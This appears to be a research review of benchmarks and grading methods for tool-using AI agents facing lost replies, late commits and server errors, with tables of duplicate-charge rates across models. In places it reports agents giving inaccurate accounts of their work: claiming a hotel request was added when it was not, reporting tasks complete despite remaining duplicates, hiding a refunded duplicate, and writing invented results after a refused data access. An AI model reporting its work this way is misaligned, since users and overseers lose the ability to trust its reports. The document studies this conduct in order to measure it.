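*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that sorts tool faults by whether they are visible and whether they last. A visible fault returns an error, while a hidden one returns plausible but wrong data. A temporary fault affects one call, while a permanent one affects every call to that tool. Every task includes at least one action with a side effect, such as sending an email or booking a flight. But when a call matches a fault, ToolMaze returns a prepared response instead of forwarding the call, so the email is never sent and a retry cannot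 duplicate it.

ToolMaze shows that models rarely check a reply that looks normal. Without a warning about possible failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 49% when a tool returned a temporary error, and about 6% when a tool returned wrong data. This is some reason to test faults that look like successes, although a redelivered charge is harder to notice than wrong data because the confirmation is genuine.

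AgentChaos instead interferes with the connection between the agent and its language model. Its 65 configurations produce errors, timeouts, and empty, shortened or corrupted responses. In a timeout, the model's answer never arrives, so the harness has no tool call to send. AgentChaos scores agents mainly on programming, mathematics and knowledge questions, and does not record side effects.

*AgentCheck* (2026) comes closer to what is needed here. It injects twelve types of fault in three families (tool execution, data quality and security) by changing the response that a tool call returns. An action may well take effect even when the changed response is an error, but according to Li, AgentCheck does not track whether it did.

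*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) tests agents with four failure modes: the tool is unreachable, responds slowly, never responds, or returns something incorrect. The tools are a calculator, a search tool, Wikipedia and a clock, none of which performs writes. When a tool never responded, the agents still answered correctly in some runs, but only in runs where they never called that tool. A model can do this for arithmetic because it can calculate the answer itself, but charging a card requires the billing service.

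A later paper, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), applies this approach to MCP and adds intermittent faults. Its injector produces errors and unanswered calls without contacting the real server, so again the requested action has not taken effect. The injector logs each fault, but a language model grades the runs without counting side effects.

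### How often do these faults happen?

No published study seems to have measured how often real services lose a reply after acting, commit late or process a request twice. Researchers chose the fault rates in the simulations. Mansoor and colleagues, for example, set the chance of a timeout after dispatch at 5%, 20% or 35%. Xu states that the tests do not establish how often real providers fail.

The closest evidence on agent tools comes from Iannillo and colleagues, who collected bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects. A language model classified 57,240 of these threads, 14,829 of them as describing failures. About 70% of the failures were explicit errors, 8% were calls that never received an answer, and under 2% were delays.

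These are shares of reported problems, and the paper warns against reading them as failure rates. People mostly report lasting faults they can reproduce, so a reply that goes missing once would rarely lead to a report. Only 104 of the failures were temporary. The categories also do not separate unanswered calls that took effect from those that did not.

Payment companies have better records, but their error logs have a similar gap. *An Exploratory Study on Faults in Web API Integration* (Aué, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2.43 million error responses from the payment company Adyen. It identified eleven causes, including "double processing", and traced most faults to invalid or missing data in the request. Some double processing may begin when a customer's software repeats a payment after a lost reply, but an error response does not show why the request came twice. If a payment succeeded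 and only its confirmation was lost, that payment would not appear among the errors.

A single average over all faults means little when testers don't know how often each fault occurs in practice. For example, an agent might never create a duplicate after a lost reply but create one after half of all late commits. Its average duplicate rate would be 5% if one fault in ten were a late commit and 45% if nine in ten were. Testers should report results for each fault separately, so that a company that knows how often each fault occurs in its own services can weight them.

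### The smallest useful set

Eight runs per action cover the distinctions that matter for most agents:

1. A run without any fault shows whether the agent can do the task and whether it creates duplicates unprompted.
2. A timeout after a lost request catches agents that give up or assume success.
3. A timeout after a lost reply catches agents that repeat the action without checking.
4. A timeout followed by a late commit catches agents that check once, find nothing and repeat the action. A delay of 90 seconds is long enough if the agent usually checks sooner.
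5. An HTTP 500 before the effect makes sure that an agent cannot pass by treating every server error as a hidden success.
6. An HTTP 500 after the effect catches agents that distrust timeouts but take an explicit error at its word.
7. Redelivery behind a normal success shows whether the action is safe when the agent receives no warning. One run per action may be enough for a comparison of models, since eight of Li's nine models had almost the same duplicate rate here.
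8. A single HTTP 503 catches agents that stop or call for help when a simple retry would do.

The test needs actions that do harm when repeated, so the choice of action matters as much as the choice of fault. In Xu's supplementary trials with lost or delayed replies, software without protection against repeats duplicated every alert and ticket update. It never duplicated a change to a case's status, because the service accepted the change only if the case still had the expected earlier status. At least one of the test's actions should have a list that is always current, and another should have a list that lags, so that the test includes stale reads.

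Some faults are worth adding only for certain products. Partial batches are worth testing if a tool accepts several changes at once, and conflicting writes are worth testing if other agents or people edit the same records. If the harness resumes work after a restart, the tester should add the crash before the effect and the crash after it, always as a pair.

The variable delay doesn't need testing until someone proposes a fixed waiting time as a remedy and needs to know how often it would be too short. Rate limits, lasting outages and renamed fields are useful controls, but a general test of how agents handle errors can cover them, because in each case the agent already knows that the action did not take effect.

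## How is a run graded when the agent's report and the final state can both mislead?

Reading the agent's final report is the easiest way to grade a run, but the report can be false. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer-support agent says it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking, but the booking's request field is still empty. ThinkingBox, Microsoft's framework for testing agents, therefore grades runs mainly by the records they leave.

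Checking the records catches an action that never happened, but it can miss a duplicate that the agent later reversed. Suppose an agent repeats the 40-dollar charge after a lost reply, notices both charges and refunds one. The customer has paid a net 40 dollars, as the task required, and the agent can truthfully report that the invoice is paid. But until the refund, the customer had paid 80 dollars, and the second charge may have overdrawn the account.

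### What the effect ledger adds

The effect ledger lists every side effect in order, including those that the agent later undoes.

| Second | Entry in the effect ledger | Net amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge A, customer C-17, 40 dollars | 40 dollars |
| 31 | Charge B, customer C-17, 40 dollars | 80 dollars |
| 50 | Refund of charge B | 40 dollars |

A grader that checks only the balance after second 50 finds no error, even though the ledger contains two charges and the task required one.

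Some end-state graders check much more than a balance. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies every table of a simulated service before and after the run and grades the difference. A run passes only if the difference contains all the required changes and no others, and a single unexplained change reduces the task's score to zero. This catches a refunded duplicate only if the service keeps a record of it. LIMBO's list of charges includes refunded ones, so the tables copied after the run would contain an extra charge and the run would fail. But if an agent publishes an announcement twice and deletes one of the posts, the final tables contain only the other, though followers may have seen both.

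Mansoor and colleagues measured how far the final state and the history can diverge. In 25 runs at their highest fault level, an agent told to retry without checking left the invoice records in the correct final state in 96% of runs but produced duplicate side effects in 76%.

End-state grading has the advantage of not requiring a fixed order of tool calls. Microsoft warns against requiring one, because an agent that reads the ticket before the booking, or repeats a query after an error, may still do the job correctly. A ledger of effects keeps this advantage, since queries change nothing and so leave no entry.

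For the same reason, the ledger should leave out requests that the service refused. In one run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent acting for one user named another user as the person resolving a permission request. The simulated service refused the request, and its state did not change. A grader that counted every requested write would have recorded a violation that never took place.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a tester might count. A physical invocation is a request the agent's software sends, and a committed mutation is a lasting change in the service. A semantic effect is the result the task asked for, such as a paid invoice. If an agent sends the 40-dollar charge twice with the same key, there are two invocations but only one mutation. Without a key, there are two invocations and two mutations. The ledger counts mutations, and the grader compares them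 with the effects the task required.

### The formulas

For each required effect j, let k_j be the number of times it should happen. Let x_j be the number of times it happened during the run, including any the agent later undid, and let ℓ_j be the number still in place at the end. Li's measures can then be written as follows.

- Task success: ℓ_j ≥ k_j for every j, and the agent damaged no unrelated record.
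- Exactly-once success: task success, and x_j ≤ k_j for every j.
- Duplicates in a run: the sum over j of max(0, x_j − k_j).
- Remaining duplicates: the sum over j of max(0, ℓ_j − k_j).
- Duplicate rate: the share of runs with at least one duplicate.

Task success allows extra effects to remain, so a run in which a customer pays 80 dollars for a 40-dollar invoice still counts as a success. Exactly-once success doesn't allow extra effects, and since no more effects can remain than happened, it requires x_j = ℓ_j = k_j.

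The grader also needs a rule to decide which ledger entries match a required effect. In LIMBO's announcement task, a post matches if it contains the version number and appears on the right network. With this rule, the grader counts a reworded second post as a duplicate, which it would miss if it compared the full text.

Collateral damage is harm to a record that the task did not target. In Li's example, the task is to refund a duplicate charge, but the agent refunds the original instead. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the writes that succeeded with those the user authorised, and notes whether any unauthorised write was visible outside the workspace, such as an email to a customer. But authorisation alone is a poor test for duplicates, because both 40-dollar charges match what the user asked for if the grader looks at each write separately.

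In LIMBO, an agent ends a run by calling the "finish" tool with the status "completed", "partial" or "failed" and a list of any operations whose outcome it doubts. A run counts as an overclaim if the agent reports "completed" but the ledger shows that the task failed or a duplicate remains. Because the report has a fixed format, a program can grade it without a language model.

### Five runs of the 40-dollar charge

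In the five invented runs below, the service charges the card at second 1, the test drops the reply, and the agent receives a timeout at second 30. Every agent ends by reporting that the task is complete.

| What the agent does next | Charges made (x) | Charges left (ℓ) | Task success | Exactly-once success | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the charges, finds one and leaves it | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
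| Charges again without checking | 2 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Charges again, finds both and refunds one | 2 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Stops without checking | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks a colleague, who finds the charge | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

All five runs achieve task success, so that measure alone can't tell these agents apart. Exactly-once success rules out both agents that charged again.

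The overclaim column is lenient. The agent that charges the customer twice and refunds one charge can report completion without mentioning the duplicate, and this isn't counted as an overclaim because no duplicate remains. The agent that stops without checking also avoids an overclaim because its report happens to be right, even though it had no evidence for it. To assess honest reporting, a tester could also measure whether the report mentions every effect the agent undid and whether the agent had evidence of completion.

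Wang gives each run one of seven labels, based on the service's records and a hidden log of the run, not the agent's final message. The labels are completed, safely aborted, safely refused, safely escalated, unsafely committed, unnecessarily failed and unresolved. The two runs with a second charge would probably count as unsafely committed, and the other three as completed. If the colleague never answered and the agent handed the invoice over as uncertain, the run would count as safely escalated.

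Wang also scores separately whether the run reached the requested state and whether the agent acted correctly. The run with the refund reached the right state, but the agent acted incorrectly because it made a duplicate charge. An agent that refuses to charge the card because someone has withdrawn its permission acts correctly without reaching the requested state.

### Why each lost reply needs a twin

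The agent that stops without checking did as well on exactly-once success as the two that found out what had happened. Their results differ only in the observation-equivalent twin, a run in which the agent gets the same timeout but the request never reached the service. The table shows the grades for the same five strategies in both runs.

| Strategy | Exactly once after a lost reply | Exactly once after a lost request | Passes the pair |
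|---|---|---|---|
| Check, and charge only if nothing is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charge again without checking | No | Yes | No |
| Charge again, then refund any extra charge | No | Yes | No |
| Stop without checking | Yes | No | No |
| Ask a colleague and follow the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every test withheld the reply to an action that had already taken effect, an agent that never retries would get a perfect score and look faster than an agent that checks whether the action took effect.

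Pairs also make guessing easy to recognise. Suppose an agent never checks whether the charge went through and repeats it with probability p. It succeeds with probability 1 − p after a lost reply and p after a lost request, so its average over the two runs is one half for any p. If its choices in the two runs are independent, it passes both with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter.

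*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) extends the pair to three hidden situations. The agent sees a timeout followed by a query that finds nothing. The original request may have failed for good, may still be in progress, or may have taken effect without showing up in the query yet. The agent makes one decision, and the test replays it in all three situations.

| Decision | Effects if the request failed | Effects if it is still in progress | Effects if the query is out of date |
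|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the matter open | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues count a retry as justified only if the original key protects it, or if what the agent saw rules out that the original attempt has taken effect or still could. Without that evidence, a retry with a different key is unjustified even if it produces exactly one effect.

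In one condition, the prompt gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna a second, invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". Its 40 decisions led to a correct, finished result in 41 of the 120 replays. Thirty of those results came from ten retries with the valid key. The other 11 came from retries with the invalid key, which worked only because the original request had failed.

Counting only duplicates would miss cases the agent left unresolved. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna retried safely in 39 of 40 decisions. When the key was labeled as unrelated and not a recommendation, Luna retried safely in only 22 of 40 and left the other 18 unresolved. Neither condition produced a duplicate, so both would have the same duplicate rate. These figures cover four simulated tasks with one decision each, so they are more useful for illustrating the scoring than for predicting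 how the model would behave over a whole job.

Unjustified decisions can also turn out well in runs without timeouts. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents in a simulated airline service had gathered enough information before changing a record. In 8 to 17% of the runs where an agent changed a record, depending on the model, it had not, yet the final state was correct.

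Pairing works only if nothing reveals which run the agent is in. Li checked for leaks in LIMBO by comparing agents' first actions after the timeout and found no sign of one. Li also compared the overall mix of first actions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each action. It ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no actions in common. The distance between the two sides of the pairs was 0.07, the same as Li would expect if the labels were random.

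### Coding what the agent did

Scores show whether a run went well, but fixing an agent also requires knowing what it did after the timeout. Li's grader sorts this behaviour into eight codes. The rules below are one way to apply those codes to the charge.

| Code | What the agent's tool calls contain after the timeout |
|---|---|
| Check then skip | A query that could show the charge, and no second charge |
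| Check then retry | A query that could show the charge, followed by a second attempt |
| Blind retry | A second attempt with no query before it and no key |
| Retry with the same key | A second attempt with the key from the first |
| Retry with a new key | A second attempt with a key that the first did not have |
| Escalate | A request for help from a person, and no second attempt before it |
| Stop without checking | The final report, with none of the above |
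| Move on | Other parts of the task, and no return to the charge |

Some runs fit more than one code. For example, an agent might check the list and then retry with the same key. It is safer to record separately whether the agent checked, whether it retried, which key it used and whether it asked for help, and then derive the code from those records using a fixed order of priority.

The program has to read the whole run, because the agent's next call may be unrelated to the failed one. In one of Li's runs, GPT-6 Astra received a timeout for a LinkedIn post and then published the announcement on Weibo. It later returned to LinkedIn, listed the posts there and escalated. A rule based only on the next call would have coded the run as moving on.

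A second attempt should count as a retry if it has the same purpose as the first, even if the wording differs. Otherwise, an agent that sends a reworded email would appear not to have retried. Only the model's own calls should count as its behaviour, since a wrapper may send queries or retries that the model never requested.

"Retry with the same key" describes only the agent's action, and the effect of that action depends on the service. LIMBO's tool for publishing posts accepts a key for every network, but only Mastodon honours it. On Mastodon, such a retry is what Wang calls a retransmission, meaning it delivers the original operation again. On Weibo, it is a logical re-execution, because it publishes a new post. The tester needs both the code and the ledger to distinguish the two cases.

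Automatic codes can also miss good behaviour. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audits programs that label agents' behaviour, using arithmetic problems in which the agent has a calculator. Some models silently ignored a wrong result from the calculator, and the program for detecting verification had no way to represent this kind of recovery. Something similar could happen after a timeout if an agent learned about the charge from a customer summary instead of the list of charges. Reading a random sample of the runs given each code would reveal most such errors.

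### How many runs are really independent?

LIMBO produces thousands of runs from only twelve task templates. If a model mishandles an email in one run of the invoice template, it will probably do the same when the names and amounts change. Treating these runs as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

Li corrects for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give about the same precision:

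n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the average number of runs per template, and r is the correlation between runs of the same template. Suppose a tester runs 10 variations of each of 12 templates, for 120 runs, and r is 0.2. Then n_eff = 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 43. It would be 120 if r were 0 and 12 if r were 1.

The difference matters most when an agent makes no mistakes. Li uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a percentage. If none of n independent runs has a duplicate, the upper end of the 95% interval is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 3% for 120 runs and 8% for 43. So an agent that creates no duplicates in 43 runs might still create one in about one run out of twelve.

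Li's figures show a similar loss of precision. On faults that a query could resolve, GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate was 0%, with an interval reaching 9%. Li ran an average of 212 such tests per model. If those tests had been independent, the interval for a model with no duplicates would have ended just below 2%. About 40 independent runs would give an upper end of 9%.

Adding more variations of the same templates soon stops helping, so the budget is better spent on new templates. With 12 templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size can never exceed 12 / 0.2 = 60, however many runs are added. Exact repeats probably add even less. When Li reran 868 situations unchanged, 96% had the same result both times on whether there was a duplicate.

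Sah and colleagues handle the same problem with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random and recalculates the result. In their main study, agents that attached keys recovered 10.7 percentage points more often than agents that simply retried, with 802 usable runs for each method. Because there were only 12 tasks to draw from, the interval for that difference is 0 to 24 points. It would be roughly 6 to 16 points if the runs were independent.

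Li avoids the bootstrap because it also fails when there are no duplicates. Every random draw then gives zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, which would wrongly suggest certainty.

A tester can compare two agents more precisely if both face the same situations, because their results can then be compared run by run. Li uses McNemar's test, which considers only the situations where one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose there are ten of these, and agent A passed nine. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The test still treats the situations as independent, so the correlation within templates is still a reason for caution.

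### Runs in which the fault never happened

Li excludes runs in which the agent never tries to charge the card, because such an agent cannot create a duplicate and should not get credit for avoiding one. Li does not report how often this happened, but it was probably rare. In 72 fault-free runs used to compare instructions, twelve for each of six models, the agents carried out every required action exactly once.

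When faults occur at random, many runs may not contain one. Mansoor and colleagues set the chance of a timeout at 5% in their mildest condition. If each of the three actions in their customer task faces that chance independently, about 86% of runs will have no timeout. A low duplicate rate in that condition may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent handles timeouts.

Excluding runs can also hide harm. Sah and colleagues match each faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task, to tell whether an agent cannot recover from the fault or cannot do the task at all. The two small open-weight models they tested completed 2,406 of 2,880 fault-free runs and 1,124 of the matching runs with a fault. The recovery rate was 39% over all pairs, or 47% over the pairs in which the agent completed the fault-free run.

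On one storage task, however, the agents failed all 240 fault-free runs, so the task has no recovery rate. They still created duplicates in 36 of the 80 faulty runs where they attached keys. Sah and colleagues keep such runs in the duplicate rate, since an agent can cause harm on a task it cannot finish.

Testers should publish the number of runs they planned, the number in which the proxy's receipts confirm the fault, and the number with a duplicate. If a fault fired in 40 of 100 runs and 20 of those had duplicates, the duplicate rate is 20% of all runs but 50% of the runs that tested how the agent handles the fault.

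## What do agents do when a query would reveal the truth?

After a lost reply, a misleading HTTP 500 or a partial batch, an agent can find out what happened by querying the service, as long as the service supports this and the agent allows for any lag. Li's first experiment with LIMBO measured how often agents do so.

Li ran nine models on the same tasks and faults in a minimal harness that allowed up to 40 tool calls per run. The middle column below covers the three faults that a query can resolve. The last column covers runs in which the agent saw a timeout or a 500 error but the action had never taken effect. Brackets show 95% intervals.

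| Model | Runs with a duplicate | Tasks completed when the action had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% [0–9] | 100% [91–100] |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% [0–9] | 99% [89–100] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% [0–10] | 98% [88–100] |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% [0–9] | 100% [91–100] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% [6–29] | 100% [91–100] |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% [4–24] | 100% [91–100] |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% [28–59] | 93% [80–98] |
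| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% [11–37] | 100% [91–100] |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% [68–92] | 98% [87–100] |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. After a lost reply, these six created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for the two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. After a misleading 500 error, the rates were 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker two.

The 8% is an average across six models, four of which created almost no duplicates on any of these faults, so nearly all of it must come from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. If each model had about the same number of runs, those two together created a duplicate after nearly a quarter of their misleading 500s.

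GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, is missing from the pooled figures because a low usage quota limited Li to 87% of the runs planned for it. The missing runs are unlikely to explain its 83% duplicate rate. If they were spread evenly across the faults and none had a duplicate, the rate would still be about 72%.

In a second experiment, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash together created duplicates in 9% of runs after a lost reply, 21% after a misleading 500 error and 25% after a partial batch. The last figure is the clearest available for partial batches alone, but only one of the twelve task templates contains a batch, so it only describes how these models handle recording database migrations.

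### Did the agents check, or just hold back?

The last column of the table shows that the agents did not simply refuse to repeat actions. When the action had not happened, they completed the task in 99% of runs, which required trying again, and created duplicates in 0.6%. So the strong models usually repeated the action if it was missing and not otherwise.

They managed this mostly by first checking whether the action had taken effect. Across all faults in which an action took effect despite an error, including late commits, frontier agents queried the service in 96% of runs where the query was always current and in 89% where it could lag. On the simulated network X, which has no list of posts, they asked the on-call colleague in 87% of runs. Agents usually used whatever source of evidence the service offered, which matters when comparing LIMBO with tests that offer none.

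Li found no evidence that agents were more careful with actions that can't be undone. After an ambiguous error, agents repeated an irreversible action (an email or a ticket comment) without checking in 9.6% of runs, and a reversible one in 6.3%. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +8.5 percentage points, so the two rates may well be equal.

### Two runs, step by step

In the run where GPT-6 Astra's LinkedIn announcement timed out, the agent posted on Weibo and then listed the 20 most recent LinkedIn posts. The announcement was presumably not among them, because the request was still in progress. The agent asked the colleague instead of posting again. It then opened the ticket, sent the summary email and correctly reported that the announcement was on LinkedIn once.

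This run involved a late commit, which is a harder case than a lost reply. If the reply alone had been lost, the post would have been on the list, and the agent could have gone straight on to the ticket.

GPT-5.4 mini had a similar job, announcing version 7.11.2 of a product called Lumen. It published the posts and opened the ticket without trouble. When it emailed the release team, the mail service sent the message but returned an HTTP 500. The agent's next call sent the email again, with the same recipient and subject. That call succeeded, so the release team received two copies, and the agent reported the task as completed.

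The agent had a tool for searching the Sent folder, though it would have had to wait for the folder to update first. It did not search, and it treated the 500 error as proof that nothing had been sent. Many models seem to do this to some degree. A timeout clearly leaves the outcome uncertain, while "internal server error" sounds as if the service failed.

### How much of this depends on the instruction?

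Every task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Few people would think to add that when asking an agent to bill three customers, so Li removed the sentence for six models and compared each run with its original.

On faults that a query can resolve, removing the sentence raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% over 414 matched pairs. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The removal mattered only when the agent had to decide whether to trust an error. It made no difference when nothing went wrong, and it did not lower the completion rate when the action had not happened.

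The very low rates in the first experiment therefore make the agents look somewhat better than they are, though only slightly for the strongest models. LIMBO gives agents two other hints that Li did not remove. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the task, states that the agent's tools act on live production systems. It also instructs the agent to finish with a list of operations whose outcome is uncertain, which fairly strongly suggests that some may be. The duplicate rate was 21% and 22% with two reworded system prompts, compared with 22% for the original, so the exact wording seems to matter little.

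The tool descriptions matter more. LIMBO's descriptions state how far each query may lag and which queries are always current. When Li deleted those statements, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% in 216 matched runs. These runs cover more faults than the three above, including some that no immediate query resolves, so the figures are not comparable with the 12% and 22% from the instruction test. The rate most likely rose because agents without the note search too soon, find nothing and conclude that nothing happened. Adding an explicit warning that an action is not idempotent did not help (the rate was 24% with the warning and 22% without), presumably because an agent that wrongly believes the first attempt failed sees no danger in retrying.

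Li also tried advising agents in the system prompt that a timeout or server error does not prove failure, and that they should check before repeating an action, respect documented delays and reuse their idempotency key. Across eight faults, the duplicate rate of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash fell from 40% to 32% and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 26% to 23%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 23%, and GPT-6 Sol went from 20% to 22%. The advice could do little for the stronger models because most of their duplicates came from late commits and redelivery, where checking does not help. A vaguer prompt to think step by step after each error about why the call had failed did not help MAI-Code-1.1-Flash (42%) and may have made Gemini slightly worse (29%).

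*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta who wrote ReliabilityBench) found a similar pattern with real software. The agents worked in an isolated installation of GitLab, a service for managing code, and the test injected tool errors and then checked the resulting files and issues. In the main comparison of 1,944 planned runs, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder, though missing results left the last two inconclusive. A revised set of advice later helped GPT-4o mini, while the stronger models already completed every recoverable case. On six related tasks not used in the revision, agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs with the new advice, against 142 with neutral feedback. Advice can help a weak model but can also do harm, so anyone who writes it should test it before relying on it.

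### Why do other studies find far more blind retries?

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026), whose paired design Li borrowed, gives a much worse impression of agents. According to Li's summary, Sun tested five models and found that they retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key. The frontier models Li tested created duplicates after one lost reply in two hundred.

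Part of the gap arises because Sun's figure counts blind retries, while Li's counts duplicates. A blind retry creates no duplicate if the original request was lost. This difference makes the two percentages hard to compare, but it can't account for a gap this wide.

The choice of models could account for much more. On identical faults, LIMBO's duplicate rates range from 0% to 83% across models, so a sample of five could produce almost any rate in that range. LIMBO also asks for exactly-once execution, which probably lowered its rates, especially for weaker models.

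But the availability of a query seems the best explanation. Sun compared a plain prompt, a prompt with advice, a status query and a stable key, and blind retries became less common when the agents had the query or the key. LIMBO's agents nearly always have a query to use or a colleague to ask. An agent that can't look anything up must either repeat the action or leave the job unfinished, and Sun's agents seem to have repeated it about half the time. If this explanation is right, the two studies agree, because Sun's figure describes agents with nothing to check.

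The format of the test matters as well. Liu and colleagues ask for only one decision, and in one of their tests GPT-5.6 Sol chose to leave the matter unresolved in all 128 calls. In LIMBO, the same model works through a whole task and can keep acting, and it created duplicates after 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings also differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a model that declines to act when asked once may still act several steps later.

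The order of the options can change how often a model retries. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 a list of four actions in every possible order. Both models retried less often when "retry" came first, by 17 to 27 percentage points, with most of the difference on two of the four tasks. In one version, GPT-5.4 retried in 56% of decisions when the option came first and in 78% when it came later. A single percentage from this kind of test therefore doesn't measure how often a model retries in general.

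Some published retry rates reflect the agent's software or instructions rather than the model's choice. Sah and colleagues report duplicates in 53% of runs under "naive retry", a setting in which the agent software reissues a failed call up to three times after any error. On the five tasks where the service had no protection against repeats, this produced a duplicate in all 400 runs. The "retry-only" agent that Mansoor and colleagues use as a baseline likewise follows an instruction to retry. These figures are useful for measuring the harm blind retries cause, but they don't show how often an agent would retry blindly if left to itself.

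### Does the way an error reaches the model change what it does?

In all of these tests, the tester or the harness chooses the form in which the model sees the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) varied that form while keeping the failure the same, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

A harness normally puts an error where the tool's reply would have gone. Woo and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. One keeps the error and adds a sentence of advice. Another deletes the failed call and its error from the conversation, and adds a note to the user's message listing which call failed, what the error was and what to do next. A third keeps the failed call and puts the same note in a new user message after it.

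The first study used tools that only look things up, such as a flight-status service, so repeating a call was always harmless. After a temporary error in the normal form, five of six models repeated the call in 0 to 37% of cases. With the note in the user's message and the failed call deleted, all six repeated it every time. Advice placed inside the tool's reply worked for some models but hardly at all for others, raising Qwen3.6-35B from 33% to 100% but Qwen3-8B only from 0% to 8%.

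Deleting the failed call had a serious side effect on Llama models. After an error that no retry could fix, such as a refusal of permission, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the normal form, 2% with the deletion, and 100% with the third form, which keeps the failed call. With the deletion, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool in all 60 cases, even when the note told it not to call any tool again, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when a new message followed the failed call. For the other models, the choice between these two forms made almost no difference on average.

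Woo and colleagues then built the third form into the software that runs the models and tried it on longer tasks. On ToolMaze, it raised the pass rate after visible errors by 14 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, which scores the final state after several rounds of work. In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access, so any results the agent wrote would be invented. Two models ran six tasks each. With the normal form, one model reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote invented results in 33%, while the other did each in 50%. With the note, the models reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing.

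Descriptions of lost-reply tests should therefore include where the error is placed as well as how it is worded. Two harnesses could place the same timeout differently and get different behaviour from the same model. How far this applies to the frontier models in LIMBO is unknown, because Woo and colleagues did not test any of them, and three commercial or public harnesses made little difference to Li's results.

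The advice itself is a more immediate danger. For most clients, the software that Woo and colleagues built classes "timed out" and "Internal Server Error" as temporary failures, and adds a note for the model that "retrying the same call is expected to succeed". If the billing service had charged the card and only the reply was lost, an agent that followed this advice would charge the customer again. Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects, but they warn of this problem. They would limit the retry advice to calls that only read, are known to be idempotent, or are protected against repeats by the service. For any other call, they want the client to find out what the first attempt did before it tries again.

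## When does checking before retrying fail?

Checking the list of charges before charging again works if the request or the reply was lost, but not if the first request is merely slow. The table below follows the 40-dollar charge when the first request commits late.

| Second | What happens | Charges on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness sends the charge, and the service puts it in a queue | 0 |
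| 30 | The harness reports a timeout | 0 |
| 35 | The agent reads the list | 0 |
| 40 | The agent charges again, and the service confirms | 1 |
| 90 | The service processes the original request | 2 |

The list was accurate at second 35, because the service had not charged the card yet. The agent wrongly concluded that no charge was coming. Reading the list again at second 45 would not help, since it would show a single charge of 40 dollars, as the task required.

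In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post announcing version 1.0.5 of a product called Juniper, and the request timed out. The agent listed the five latest posts, published the announcement again and listed the posts once more. It then opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed. The original post also went out, at second 90, so the announcement appeared twice.

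Real services keep working on requests after the caller has given up. Newton-King, in *Reliable gRPC services with deadlines and cancellation*, describes how this happens in gRPC, a system that lets one program call another over a network. When the deadline passes, the caller gets an error at once, but the server keeps running the call until its code finishes. To stop it sooner, the developer has to pass a cancellation signal to each slow operation inside the call, such as a database query.

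### Why better checking cannot solve this

Li proves that every checking strategy has this weakness. The proof concerns an action that does harm when repeated and has no idempotency key, as a charge would if the billing tool did not accept one. After the timeout, either the request is lost and no charge follows, or the service charges the card d seconds later. Whatever strategy the agent follows, it learns only from replies and from queries that show completed charges.

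Suppose the strategy always gets the invoice paid within T seconds of the timeout if the request was lost.

1. If the request was lost, the customer pays only if the agent charges again, so the agent must do this within T seconds.
2. If the request is late and d is greater than T, every query during those T seconds returns the same result as if the request had been lost.
3. The agent therefore sees the same thing in both cases until it charges again, so it also charges again when the request is late.
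4. The original charge goes through after d seconds, and the customer has paid twice.

An agent that always finishes within ten minutes of a timeout will thus duplicate any charge that arrives later than that. Li's version requires d to exceed T plus the query's lag. The argument works without adding the lag, because a lag only hides the original charge for longer.

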